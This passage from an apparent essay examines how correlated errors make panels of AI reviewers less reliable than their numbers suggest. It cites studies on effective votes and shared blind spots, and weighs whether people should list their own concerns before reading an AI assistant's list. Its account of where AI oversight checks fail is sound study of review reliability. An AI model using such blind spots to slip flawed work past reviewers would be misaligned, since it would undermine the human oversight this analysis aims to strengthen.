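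A unanimous panel of AI reviewers is less reassuring than it looks if the reviewers share blind spots. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of serious flaws. If they erred independently, the chance that nine reviewers would all miss a given flaw would be about one in two million. But suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, and the rest are independent. Two reviewers together would then miss about 11% of serious flaws, and nine or even a hundred would still miss about 10%.

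Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured something close to this with nine models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli used a standard formula for how many independent votes a group of k judges is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

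The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more such judges could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more correlated.

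Panels of people did better, with an estimated four to six effective votes. But the comparison favours people, because a verdict counted as wrong if it differed from that of most human annotators, and people disagree about many of the sentences. This probably also inflates the 9.1%, since some of those unanimous verdicts may have been defensible.

Choosing reviewers from different companies doesn't necessarily help much. Kohli's three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity can disappoint even when it does reduce the correlation. If two reviewers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability:

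p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers each accept 25% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, 13% of false claims are accepted by both. Replacing one reviewer with an equally accurate but less similar one, which lowers the correlation to 0.26, reduces that overlap only to 11%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting both error rates to 20% reduces it to just under 10%.

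Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the activity another way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second reviewer may therefore be more useful than one that differs more from the first.

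Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. But if both models accept only the false claim, the method misses the error, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones.

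All of these studies gave the models a question and counted wrong answers, so they did not directly measure coverage failures, which are questions that nobody asks. The questions that different models generate may vary more than their answers do, though the finding about creative tasks suggests otherwise. Until someone measures this, agreement among AI reviewers that a plan has no further problems is fairly weak evidence that it has none.

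### Whose list comes first

Whether help widens or narrows the search for a particular danger depends on how likely the assistant is to raise it and how much its list discourages the person from thinking further. Let h be the chance that a person working alone would think of the danger. Let a be the chance that the assistant mentions it, and h′ the chance that the person still thinks of it after reading a list that leaves it out. The chance that somebody raises the danger is then:

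- h without help
- a + (1 − a)h′ if the person reads the assistant's list first
- h + (1 − h)a if the person finishes their own list before looking at the assistant's

Suppose a person alone would think of a danger 40% of the time, but only 20% of the time after reading a list without it. The results for a danger that the assistant usually mentions and one that it rarely mentions are:

| Chance that the assistant mentions it | No help | Assistant's list first | Own list first |
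|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 68% | 76% |
| 5% | 40% | 24% | 43% |

With these figures, reading the assistant's list first is better than no help for any danger the assistant mentions more than a quarter of the time. Most dangers in an ordinary review may well be of that kind, in which case an experiment that counts faults would show that help works. Reading the list first could still make people more likely to miss the rare danger that matters most. If people write their own list first, they avoid this risk, provided they don't later drop a concern because of the assistant's list. That could easily happen, much as OpenAI set aside its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.

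The evidence that people should list their own concerns before seeing an AI's is limited. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. But agreeing with a decision is different from failing to think of a danger, and none of the experiments with CriticGPT, AdaTest or Weaver compared people who listed their concerns before seeing the AI's with people who listed them afterwards. Separate lists also have overlap that can support a rough capture–recapture estimate of how many concerns both missed.

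The form of the help probably matters too, since a person can investigate a suggested topic but has a reason to stop once a check passes. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that coding tools should show what a passing check establishes and which requirements nobody has tested, though they haven't tried this yet. Such a tool would have flagged the refunds, assuming it could recognise them as untested.

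The effect of a reminder that the AI makes mistakes may not last long. In one experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had visibly failed. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. The second group had only six people, so the drop could be much smaller than it looks, but it is what we would expect if each success makes the next check seem less necessary.

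In this study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. The beginners weren't correspondingly less confident. Beginners therefore have the most to gain from an assistant that suggests what to check, but they are also the least able to tell a real bug from an imaginary one or to notice what the suggestions leave out.

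Nobody who approves hundreds of small changes a day can list their own concerns about each one, and most of the changes wouldn't be worth the time. A reviewer could do this only for decisions that are hard to reverse. The inventor's decision to publish is one of these, and he could easily have taken half an hour to write his own list before he opened the assistant's.
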